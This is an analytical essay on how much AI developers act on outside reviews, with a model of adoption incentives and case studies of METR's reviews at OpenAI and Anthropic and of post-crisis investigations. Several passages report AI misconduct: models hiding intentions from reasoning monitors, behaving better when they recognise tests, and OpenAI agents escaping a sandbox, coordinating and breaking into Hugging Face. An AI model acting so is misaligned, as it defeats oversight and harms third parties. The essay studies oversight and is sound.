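Skreta and Veldkamp's *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* shows that published ratings can be biased even when every agency gives an unbiased estimate, as long as the seller chooses which ones to disclose. If three honest reviewers scored a company's safety practices at 50, 60 and 70, and the company published only the 70, the public would see a score 10 points above the average. The problem grows with the complexity of the asset, because honest estimates then differ more. This is a concern for reviews of AI governance, where experts disagree about what good practice is.

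An older model seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999), a certifier with no competitors does best by revealing only whether quality meets a minimum standard, and competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything. But as Bolton and colleagues explain, certifiers in that model commit to a disclosure rule in advance, whereas rating agencies do not. More competition among AI reviewers might therefore help if they all had to publish under fixed terms, but do harm if each developer could choose its reviewer and the terms.

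Bolton and colleagues would make sellers pay before they see the rating, which in their model removes the incentive to inflate it. They would also require publication of every rating a seller requests, so that sellers can't hide the ones they dislike. But they warn that an agency with a guaranteed fee may put in less effort. For AI, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) similarly says that evaluators should avoid payments that depend on the outcome. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) goes further and recommends that companies fund evaluations without choosing the evaluator.

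The comparison with credit ratings is only partly fair. METR takes no fees from developers, and a developer usually chooses its reviewer before the work starts, so it can't pick the most favorable of several finished reports unless it has secretly commissioned more than one. But the need for continued access can give a reviewer some of the same incentive to be lenient that a fee would, although the reviewer also has a reputation to protect. Field experiments in other industries have tested how much such incentives matter for auditors.

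Paying reviewers for each fault they find can fail to keep them thorough. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) show this in *Both eyes open*, using a model in which AI companies must hire private regulators and can see how thorough a regulator is before deciding how safe to be. A thorough regulator deters companies from behaving unsafely, so it finds no faults, earns nothing and has little reason to stay thorough. Paying regulators in every case except when they miss something they should have caught works better. Unlike invited reviewers, these regulators can force a company to slow down, but the problem with paying per fault applies to both.

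### A simple rule for when a company says yes

The four channels and the reputational account can be put into one inequality. A company adopts a recommendation if

**V + pR ≥ C + TL**

- **V** is the benefit to the company itself, such as fewer accidents.
- **p** is the chance that outsiders learn of a refusal.
- **R** is what it costs the company if they do.
- **C** is the direct cost of the change.
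- **T** is the delay it causes, in weeks.
- **L** is what the company loses to its rivals for each week of delay.

Reviewers who tell managers something new raise V as the managers see it. Supporting staff who already wanted the change has much the same effect, because it gets managers to consider V properly. Publicity affects p and R, while rivals' behaviour mainly affects L. The idea of a penalty that applies only if someone finds out is an old one in this field. In the race model of *To regulate or not* (2019), a developer that cuts corners has some chance of being exposed in each round and loses that round's earnings if it is.

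In an example with invented numbers, reviewers advise Larkfield to hold back its next model for two weeks while engineers extend the monitoring system. Let V = 2, p = 0.5, R = 6, C = 1 and T = 2, with money in millions of dollars. The left side is 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 5. If competition is mild and L = 1, the right side is 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, and Larkfield adopts the advice. If competition is fierce and L = 3, the right side is 1 + 2 × 3 = 7, and Larkfield refuses the same advice even though its merits haven't changed.

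How large L might be for real developers is hard to say, but Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, offers a rough comparison from a model of three AI labs. Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must cut the total hazard of a catastrophe before a lab will accept it. Under a common rule that sets the same pace for every lab, the answer is 0.25% a month, which is just the cost of waiting for profits. For a lab in a race it is

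N*r* + *κ*(N − 1)*π*

where N is the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate, *κ* how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning and *π* the prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, this comes to about 8.3%, or 33 times as much. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 points of it.

That large figure depends partly on Gan's assumptions. Gan chose *κ* so that labs would devote half their computing power to research, and assumed a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance is 25%, the racing lab's hurdle is about seven times that of the common rule, so the direction of the result seems more reliable than its size. Gan also concludes that the voluntary audits in the White House accord would not slow the race, because they don't change what each lab gains from speed, though they could make development safer at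 a given speed.

### What changes if rivals adopt too

When Larkfield's rivals accept the same two-week delay, L falls to zero only if their delay depends on Larkfield's. If they will wait whatever Larkfield does, refusing would put Larkfield two weeks ahead, and giving up that lead is also a loss. The table keeps the numbers from the illustration and changes only L.

| What rivals do | L | Benefit against cost | Larkfield |
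|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on at full speed | 3 | 5 against 7 | Refuses |
| Delay only if Larkfield does | 0 | 5 against 1 | Adopts |
| Delay regardless, and a week's lead is worth 3 | 3 | 5 against 7 | Refuses |
| Delay regardless, and a week's lead is worth only 1 | 1 | 5 against 3 | Adopts |

So a rival's unconditional promise helps through L only if a developer would lose more by falling behind than it would gain by getting ahead. Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a game where they chose each round between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. The unsafe move also earned more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback. People chose it more often after their opponent did, and tended to choose it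 more when they were behind.

These findings were exploratory, made after the data failed to support the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. The effect of the opponent's last move persisted across several versions of the analysis, while the effect of being ahead or behind was less reliable. The players were also individuals in a short game, not a board deciding whether to delay a product.

Gan's model gives less reason for hope about one company going first. When one of the three labs slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals cut the share of computing power they use for research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if all three slow down together. Even if all three agreed to slow down, each would gain by secretly speeding up again. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*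 (2021) finds that pledges work well in a race when peers or an institution punish those who break them. A non-binding review carries no such punishment beyond R.

R may rise when rivals accept, since a company that refuses alone is easier to criticise. If R rose from 6 to 10, the left side would reach 7, just enough for Larkfield to adopt even with L at 3.

### A public body with a fixed budget

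A public health agency that received the same advice would have no rivals to lose ground to. L would be zero, leaving 5 against 1, so the agency should adopt the advice even if the change took far longer than two weeks.

The agency is limited by its budget. Suppose reviewers make five recommendations like this one, each costing 1, and the agency has only 3 to spend this year. All five pass the test, but the agency can carry out only three, so its adoption rate is 60%. It might carry out the other two next year. We would therefore expect public bodies to reject or postpone expensive advice, and developers in a close race to reject advice that is slow to carry out. A difference in their adoption rates wouldn't by itself show that competition was the cause.

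### What the model leaves out

V includes only the company's own benefit. In Gan's model, each of three equal labs counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, because the rest falls on the other two, and counts none of the harm to the public. A company can therefore refuse advice even when following it would be well worthwhile for everyone else. It can also adopt bad advice, because the inequality can hold even when the reviewers are wrong.

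The inequality also assumes that recommendations are fixed. But a company can choose a reviewer who is unlikely to ask for delays, and a reviewer who wants another invitation can leave out anything the company would reject. The adoption rate would then be 100 percent. The company might also announce that it has adopted a change and then do very little, which avoids the consequences of a public refusal without the burden of making the change. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* found such a gap between policy and practice in ethics work.

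Nobody outside the company can measure V, R or L, so an analyst could explain almost any decision afterwards by picking suitable numbers. The inequality is more useful for predicting whether adoption should rise or fall when one term changes.

### Three predictions

**Companies adopt easy fixes more often than delays.** If the monitoring change caused no delay, T would be zero and Larkfield would accept it at 5 against 1, however strong the competition. The reputational account predicts the same thing, so a long list of easy fixes isn't evidence for one account over the other. If a company accepts a substantial delay it had not already planned, that is much better evidence that a review has influence.

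**Publication raises adoption.** If a refusal were certain to become public, p would rise from 0.5 to 1 and the left side from 5 to 8, which exceeds the 7 that made Larkfield refuse. Outsiders would need to see both the recommendation and what the company did about it. Larkfield would adopt the easy fix even in secret, at 2 against 1, so publication should matter most for the harder requests. Publication may also deter some companies from inviting a review, and those companies would never appear in the adoption figures.

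**A rival's acceptance raises adoption further.** In the illustration with L at 3, Larkfield would accept a delay of up to about nine days when p is 0.5, and about 16 days when a refusal is certain to become public. If a rival's acceptance then lowered L to 1, Larkfield would accept up to seven weeks. The effect should be strongest when each company's delay depends on the others' and all of them can check that the others are waiting.

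## Reviews whose recommendations can be traced: METR at OpenAI and Anthropic

The clearest public record of what developers do with invited advice comes from METR's reviews at OpenAI and Anthropic between the summer of 2025 and November 2026. For several of these reviews, METR published what it had asked for and what the developer did next. Almost all of them are methodology reviews, and none examined how either company's leaders make decisions, so they are only indirect evidence about governance reviews.

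### OpenAI's tests for gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. A developer cannot withdraw such a model or add safeguards to it later, and a skilled user can *fine-tune* it, or train it further on data they choose. Before the release, OpenAI therefore fine-tuned a copy as an attacker might, training it to comply with unsafe requests and giving it further training in biology and hacking. It tested whether this copy reached the "High" level of the company's Preparedness Framework.

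According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), three outside parties checked this method: METR, SecureBio and an individual expert, Daniel Kang. They read an early draft of OpenAI's paper and details of the training data, and had one hour to question the researchers. METR sent back 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent.

OpenAI had limited in advance the advice METR could give. According to METR, a recommendation had to concern extra tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, matter for catastrophic risk, and be something OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days using data it could get. METR did not consider whether OpenAI should release the model. An earlier version of the guidelines had also allowed advice on safeguards, and METR made one low-priority suggestion about them.

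METR reports that OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted. METR's own figures add up to eight.

| Kind of recommendation | Made | Implemented | Urgent ones implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's abilities | 7 | 5 | 4 of 4 |
| Extra tests | 6 | 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 | None made |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 0 of 1 |
| **Total** | **17** | **8** | **5 of 6** |

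The difference may come from METR's urgent request for clear criteria for when a model has reached "High". OpenAI lists this recommendation as implemented because it clarified the criteria in its paper, but METR calls it only partly addressed because OpenAI never published the scores a model would need to reach. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them.

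OpenAI's published totals are harder to reconcile with METR's. OpenAI says it acted on 11 of 22 recommendations from the three reviewers, including nine of the 12 urgent ones. If METR made 17 of the 22, the other two reviewers made only five between them. But METR marked only six of its own as urgent, which leaves six urgent recommendations for the other two to have made. OpenAI may have merged overlapping suggestions or labelled some of them differently. The adoption rate evidently varies with how each side counts recommendations, even when both publish more detail than usual.

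### What OpenAI changed and what it refused

By METR's count, OpenAI carried out five of the six urgent recommendations but only three of the other 11. That could mean OpenAI took METR's priorities seriously, or that both organisations independently saw the same problems as serious.

Several of the urgent items concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find the fault in a laboratory procedure. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert scores on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. A flaw in ProtocolQA could therefore decide whether a model counted as "High". OpenAI fixed problems that had inflated the scores on an earlier version of the test and ran all the models again. It also trained the attack copy of gpt-oss on procedures with deliberate errors, and reported how often a model had failed because it refused to answer rather than because it lacked the ability.

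OpenAI also added a new test, TroubleshootingBench, which draws on 52 laboratory procedures that are not available online. The attack copy stayed below the expert scores on both tests. If it had scored above them, the Safety Advisory Group would have had a reason to object to the release, so these changes could have mattered a good deal, though they did not.

In the model card, OpenAI explains why it refused three urgent recommendations:

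- **Let the model try each task several times and keep the best answer, on every test.** OpenAI had already done some of this elsewhere and expected little from repeating it.
- **Stop using ProtocolQA to decide whether a model is "High".** The reviewer thought the test covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI said it gave a safety signal that no other test did, and that wider changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release.
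- **Compare how often open and closed models refuse.** OpenAI's past testing suggested that closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in tasks, so it expected to learn little.

None of these matches any of METR's six urgent items, so they probably came from the other reviewers. One of those reviewers wanted OpenAI to stop relying on ProtocolQA, while METR wanted the company to make it more reliable. A company that gets conflicting advice can't adopt all of it, so an adoption rate below 100% doesn't always mean the company was reluctant.

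The card gives no reasons for the remaining eight refusals, although OpenAI privately told METR why it had turned down METR's suggestions. The published reasons are mostly technical, and none mentions rivals. But before the reviewers started, OpenAI had excluded the advice most likely to involve rivals.

### How the scope raises the adoption rate

In the inequality from the previous section, a company refuses good advice when the delay is long and rivals are close. OpenAI's guidelines capped the work at 14 business days and excluded the release decision, so any recommendation METR could make would have caused little delay. We would therefore expect a fairly high adoption rate even if OpenAI were unwilling to lose even a week to a competitor.

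Comparing adoption rates between reviews is misleading unless the reviewers were free to ask for similar things. If METR had been free to make eight more recommendations, such as postponing the release or publishing the thresholds, and OpenAI had refused them all, its adoption rate would have fallen from 8 of 17 (47%) to 8 of 25 (32%), even though OpenAI would have made the same changes.

A narrow scope is practical because staff working towards a release date can use advice that fits the time they have. It also makes a modest result look better. When a company announces that it adopted half of its reviewers' recommendations, the public doesn't learn from this that the reviewers could not recommend delaying the release.

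The case that METR caused the changes is fairly good, but it lacks an important piece of evidence, a comparison of OpenAI's published paper with the early draft the reviewers read. That comparison could show what changed after their comments. METR originally mentioned some of the differences when it discussed the criteria for "High", but OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. METR says the removal did not change its conclusions.

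TroubleshootingBench shows why the comparison would help. OpenAI had scientists write out procedures they had used themselves, had independent experts review the questions, and tested 12 people with PhDs for comparison. Doing all of that from scratch in 14 business days would be fast, so OpenAI may have already started on the test when the reviewers asked for something like it.

### The 2025 pilot at Anthropic

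Around the same time, METR began reviewing Anthropic's written arguments about risk, starting with a pilot that ran from August 20 to late October 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concerns Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, for example by poisoning the data used to train later models.

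METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not pushed the model to make its written reasoning look harmless. The model writes this reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic's monitors check it for bad intentions. If training penalizes a model for writing down such intentions, the model may learn to leave them out and still act on them.

Anthropic first answered that there had been only negligible pressure of this kind. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. It later published information about the issue alongside another model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

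This is probably the easiest change in METR's reviews to credit to the reviewer. Anthropic had already answered and had no apparent plan to recheck its answer. METR's question led to an investigation, and Anthropic changed the report because of the findings. The error also concerned something that nobody could have discovered by testing the finished model.

METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them privately, but METR had done only one interview when it wrote its review. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

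METR sorts its objections by severity. A *significant* issue creates real uncertainty about a claim without overturning the report's main conclusion, while a *critical* issue would make METR significantly disagree with that conclusion. An earlier version of the pilot review had six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version had three and nine, and some of those were new, so Anthropic must have dealt with more than 11 of the earlier objections. METR agreed that the risk was very low. Anthropic made no changes to METR's text in its publication review.

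### The Opus 4.6 sabotage report

Anthropic used a similar process for its next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. It sent METR a draft on February 11, 2026, received METR's draft review on February 25 and returned a revised report on March 3. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* lists two significant issues and six minor ones that METR dropped because of the revisions.

One of the significant issues was METR's objection that Anthropic attributed the danger of misaligned goals mainly to reinforcement learning, when such goals could also arise at other stages of training. The other was METR's request that Anthropic state more clearly which abilities a model would need to commit sabotage, preferably in a testable form.

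METR kept these apart from objections that Anthropic had answered privately. For instance, one objection that METR originally rated as significant was the lack of information on whether training tasks rewarded a model for seeking power. Anthropic then told METR more about its automated scan of those tasks, including that the scan had failed on 4% of them and that people had done a basic check that this 4% looked no more worrying than the rest. METR downgraded the issue to minor. The distinction is useful because a shorter list of objections can mean that the company improved its report or only that the reviewer learned more.

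The largest disagreement remained unresolved. METR thought that Opus 4.6 might recognise when Anthropic was testing it and behave better than usual, which would make good test results less reassuring. METR also pressed Anthropic to monitor close to 100% of its Claude Code sessions, in which the model writes and runs software, instead of 10%. This would have taken more effort than rewriting an argument, and it was still on METR's list of recommendations after the revisions.

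METR published its reviews of both the original and the revised report, so readers could see how the report had looked before METR commented on it. It advised readers to use the review of the original. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but didn't use it. During the publication review, METR rephrased one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

### Sixteen employees and a missing answer

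METR's next review, which began on March 6, 2026, shows more clearly where Anthropic stopped following the advice. It covered the section of the February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy for its models, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold.

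METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes several problems with the survey. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would therefore have given the same answer as sixteen who put it at 1%, though 40% would be alarming and 1% reassuring. Staff also learned from the survey's title and introduction that its purpose was to help rule out a dangerous level of ability, and one table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

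Five of the 16 had at first given more worrying answers: three thought a replacement was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five afterwards and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model. It didn't follow up with staff who had given reassuring answers. From the summaries it received, METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but pointed out that people may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey.

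While answering METR's questions, Anthropic disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the crucial question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. The correct result was that 15 people chose the lowest option and one gave no direct answer.

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft review on April 14. On April 27 it sent two versions of the finished review. The original assessed the risk report as it stood. The updated version assumed that Anthropic would make two corrections:

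- It would say that one participant had not directly answered the question.
- It would add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements, because staff had considered only modest ones.

On that basis, METR removed one significant issue and one minor issue, leaving four significant and three minor ones. It therefore expected Anthropic to resolve only two of its nine objections, both of which needed only a few words. METR was still waiting for the corrections when it published, and promised another review if the changes to the report affected its opinion.

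The remaining objections would have taken more work. Three of the significant ones concerned evidence or reasoning that Anthropic could not fix by editing a sentence:

- The survey's answers were too coarse to rule out a large risk.
- Earlier research by METR suggested that staff are poor judges of how much AI affects their work.
- Anthropic had not shown that AI research would be the first dangerous field that models could automate.

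The fourth concerned Anthropic's argument itself, which tried to show that its model could not *fully* automate AI research. METR replied that progress could become dangerously fast well before that point, for example if AI ran and analysed every experiment while people chose the overall direction.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on its own tests and on months of use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the report's evidence.

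Anthropic could have vetoed all of this, but it didn't, and it made no redactions. It may have held back from a veto partly because a veto would have been hard to hide, as it had let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but no veto.

### Whether the advice lasted

METR had recommended surveying more people, wording the questions more neutrally, and either offering an answer such as "Very unlikely" (below 1%) or letting respondents enter their own percentage. Anthropic had a chance to follow this advice for its next risk report, published in August 2026, but it remains unclear whether the company ran a better survey.

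METR had also asked for earlier signs of faster progress, and there is more evidence that Anthropic moved in that direction. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, describes a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%. These scores give more detail than a survey in which the lowest answer covers everything below 50%.

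But Anthropic had other reasons to look for new measures. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the document, notes that models had by then reached the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests. In February, before METR reviewed that section, Anthropic was already watching for signs of faster progress. It might have expanded this work without outside advice.

Rough estimates by staff also continued. In October, employees using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These figures came partly from informal Slack polls. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity is a poor guide to the speed of a whole company, as Infobae's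 *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. The question in the polls differed from the one in the February survey, so the polls don't prove that Anthropic ignored the advice, but they share some of the survey's weaknesses.

Two older pieces of METR's advice can be traced over a longer period. In October 2025, METR warned that models might recognise Anthropic's tests, and suggested measuring how well they could. In March 2026, the same problem was its main objection to the Opus 4.6 report. In August, Anthropic still argued that this awareness only partly undermined its tests, and thezvi thought Anthropic was playing the problem down. Anthropic may have done useful work on the problem in the meantime, but it had not settled the disagreement.

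METR had also advised Anthropic in 2025 to avoid unnecessary pressure on its models' written reasoning, and found it promising that Anthropic had suggested steps towards this. Yet thezvi's account puts one of the disclosures in the August 2026 report under the heading "Exposing the Chain of Thought Reasoning To Grading Pressure Quite a Lot". Either the problem came back or Anthropic discovered more of it later. The 2025 review led to a more accurate report, but it doesn't seem to have ended the practice the report had misdescribed.

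### METR's reviews of the August report

The Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an outside review of the August report when it came out, according to thezvi. METR reviewed two sections anyway.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as fairly lightweight. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report because they started before METR's broader access began. Anthropic again had a veto and again made no redactions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi sums up that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

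In that section, Anthropic had raised its own rating of the risk from "very low" to "low". METR's earlier criticisms would support a more cautious rating, but Anthropic also had stronger models by then, and the Hugging Face break-in had just shown what AI agents could do at another company. There is no good way to tell how much each factor mattered.

METR put far more work into the section on automated research. Anthropic's policy sets an early-warning threshold for this. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes it as the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its AI development. The August report put the company just short of this point, and Anthropic invited METR to check this assessment.

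The public version was more confident than the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

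The numerical gap is small, but it matters because the threshold is two. Readers of the public report would have thought Anthropic was confident it had not reached the threshold, when the private report showed that Anthropic was unsure. METR could find this difference only because it had access to both versions.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

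### How fast Anthropic's research was going

On the same day, METR published the results of an 11-week study inside Anthropic. Unlike in its reviews of risk reports, METR made its own estimate instead of only checking Anthropic's. Its best guess was that, by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, Infobae reports.

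Much of the public evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR's data included three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October, so outsiders could not have made the same calculation.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Its best guess was that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, but it was very unsure of that figure. The index may also exaggerate progress because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes some disagreement within METR's team.

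Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought Anthropic had made the right decision. He also promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

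Five days later, on November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this judgment on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from its current models.

METR had found it plausible that the models Anthropic already had in July were over the threshold. If Anthropic had agreed, it would have admitted that its August report may have been wrong. By citing future models as its reason, Anthropic reached the same practical result without conceding METR's criticism.

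METR's review may well have brought the announcement forward. Only days before the filing, it gave the public an outside estimate of about two, and one of METR's staff was saying the threshold already looked crossed. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and leaving the subject out of a filing then could have been legally risky.

However, Anthropic's published estimates were already rising towards two. thezvi notes that it had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier, with the release of Opus 5.5, and of about 1.7 times with Haiku 5.5. McCandlish said that Anthropic had arranged METR's study earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. Without METR, the company might still have announced a few weeks or months later that it had met the threshold. The order of events doesn't show whether METR prompted the announcement, because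 Anthropic had to read the findings before publication to redact them and could have been preparing its response for some time.

### How far up the scale the changes went

The table places the changes on the four levels and rates the evidence that METR's advice caused them.

| Change | Level | Evidence that the review caused it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI repeated and extended its tests of gpt-oss | Procedure, for one release | Fairly good; OpenAI credits its reviewers, but the early draft is confidential |
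| OpenAI clarified its assumptions and reported refusals separately | Document | Fairly good, for the same reason |
| Anthropic corrected its account of training pressure in 2025 | Document | Strong; METR's question prompted the investigation |
| Anthropic suggested steps to reduce that pressure | Procedure, if carried out | Moderate; the problem reappears in the August 2026 report |
| Anthropic revised its arguments about Opus 4.6 | Document | Strong; METR lists the objections it dropped |
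| Anthropic was to correct its account of the staff survey | Document | Strong, if it made the corrections |
| Anthropic reported more detailed measures of research ability | Procedure | Weak; its older tests had become too easy |
| Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk | Document | Weak; stronger models and other events also explain it |
| Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold | Document, with new safeguards due as a result | Uncertain; its own estimates were already rising |

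The threshold announcement could change budgets and staffing if Anthropic carries out its planned security and monitoring work, but it doesn't oblige the company to slow down. In a list quoted by thezvi, a critic points out that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitment to slow or stop when it can't give enough assurance about the risks.

None of the listed changes affected a decision to release a model, and METR didn't request such a change in the recommendations it published in 2025 and the first half of 2026. This is largely because of timing. The Claude models were already in public use when METR finished reviewing them. METR reviewed the gpt-oss tests before the release, but OpenAI had excluded the release itself from the review's scope.

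The delay also made it easier for METR to agree with Anthropic. METR was confident that Opus 4.6 was safe partly because people had used it for months without serious trouble, and a reviewer would not have had that evidence before release. With only the February report, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion about automated research, and Anthropic would have had to decide whether to release the model anyway.

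## Reviews after a crisis: OpenAI in 2024 and 2026

METR's reviews of tests and risk reports changed documents and procedures but not release decisions. A crisis could give outsiders more influence, because a company in trouble gains more from a credible investigation and loses more by ignoring one. OpenAI has invited outsiders to investigate after two crises. In 2024 a law firm finished examining the board's dismissal of Sam Altman, and in 2026 METR and Redwood Research examined the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The law firm's work was closer to a governance review because it concerned the conduct of the company's leaders, while the 2026 investigation was mostly about how models behaved.

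### The law firm and the board

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors (Fortune, 2023). About 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI agreed to take him back under a new board.

Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, made up the committee that oversaw the review. They interviewed several law firms and chose WilmerHale in December, according to Altman and Taylor's *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. WilmerHale's task was to review the events surrounding the dismissal. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews with former directors, executives and other witnesses. They also looked at management and governance problems that the old board had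 heard about, and at others that the lawyers discovered.

OpenAI announced the results of WilmerHale's review on March 8, 2024. The firm found that the previous board had acted within its powers but had dismissed Altman quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond. It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The committee recommended that the board endorse the decision to rehire him, and he rejoined the board.

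OpenAI published a summary of the findings but kept the report private, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes. WilmerHale found that the old board's public statement accurately described its reasons, but readers can't tell from the summary whether the lawyers thought Altman had in fact misled anyone, or whether they recommended any changes to how OpenAI was run.

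The board announced several changes on the same day:

- three new directors
- new corporate governance guidelines
- a stricter conflict of interest policy
- an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors
- additional board committees, including one on mission and strategy

New committees and a hotline are structural changes, the third of the four levels, so they rank above almost everything METR's reviews achieved. But the evidence that the review caused them is weak. Taylor had told staff in November, before the committee had picked a law firm, that the board would add directors and improve the governance structure. WilmerHale may have influenced the details, but without its report, outsiders can't compare its advice with what the board did.

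The hotline is the most interesting item on the list because the review may have lacked something similar. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to give information to the investigators. OpenAI said that many employees had cooperated. Both statements can be true, since the employees with the most damaging information are unlikely to be the ones most willing to cooperate openly.

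The committee was also in an awkward position because its two members had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back. A finding that he should have stayed dismissed would have called that settlement into question. WilmerHale accepted that the old board had stated its reasons accurately, so it did not simply take Altman's side. Even so, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, responded to the result with a pointed statement about deception and manipulation.

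### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal test of hacking ability escaped their isolated environment, coordinated through an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face's systems. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on July 20, a week after it ended.

OpenAI disclosed its involvement the next day and promised a technical report. Pressure for details seems to have grown quickly, judging by the headline of Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for "radical transparency" and $100 million in computing resources for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. On July 29, OpenAI reached an agreement with METR and Redwood.

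Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, list the seven questions they agreed to answer:

1. Which models were involved, and what was OpenAI using them for?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
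7. Did the design of the test contribute?

METR had already published a proposal for what such an investigation should cover. The first six questions closely match items in that proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement left out three other topics METR had proposed: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned fixes. None of the seven questions called for recommendations, so there is no adoption rate to calculate.

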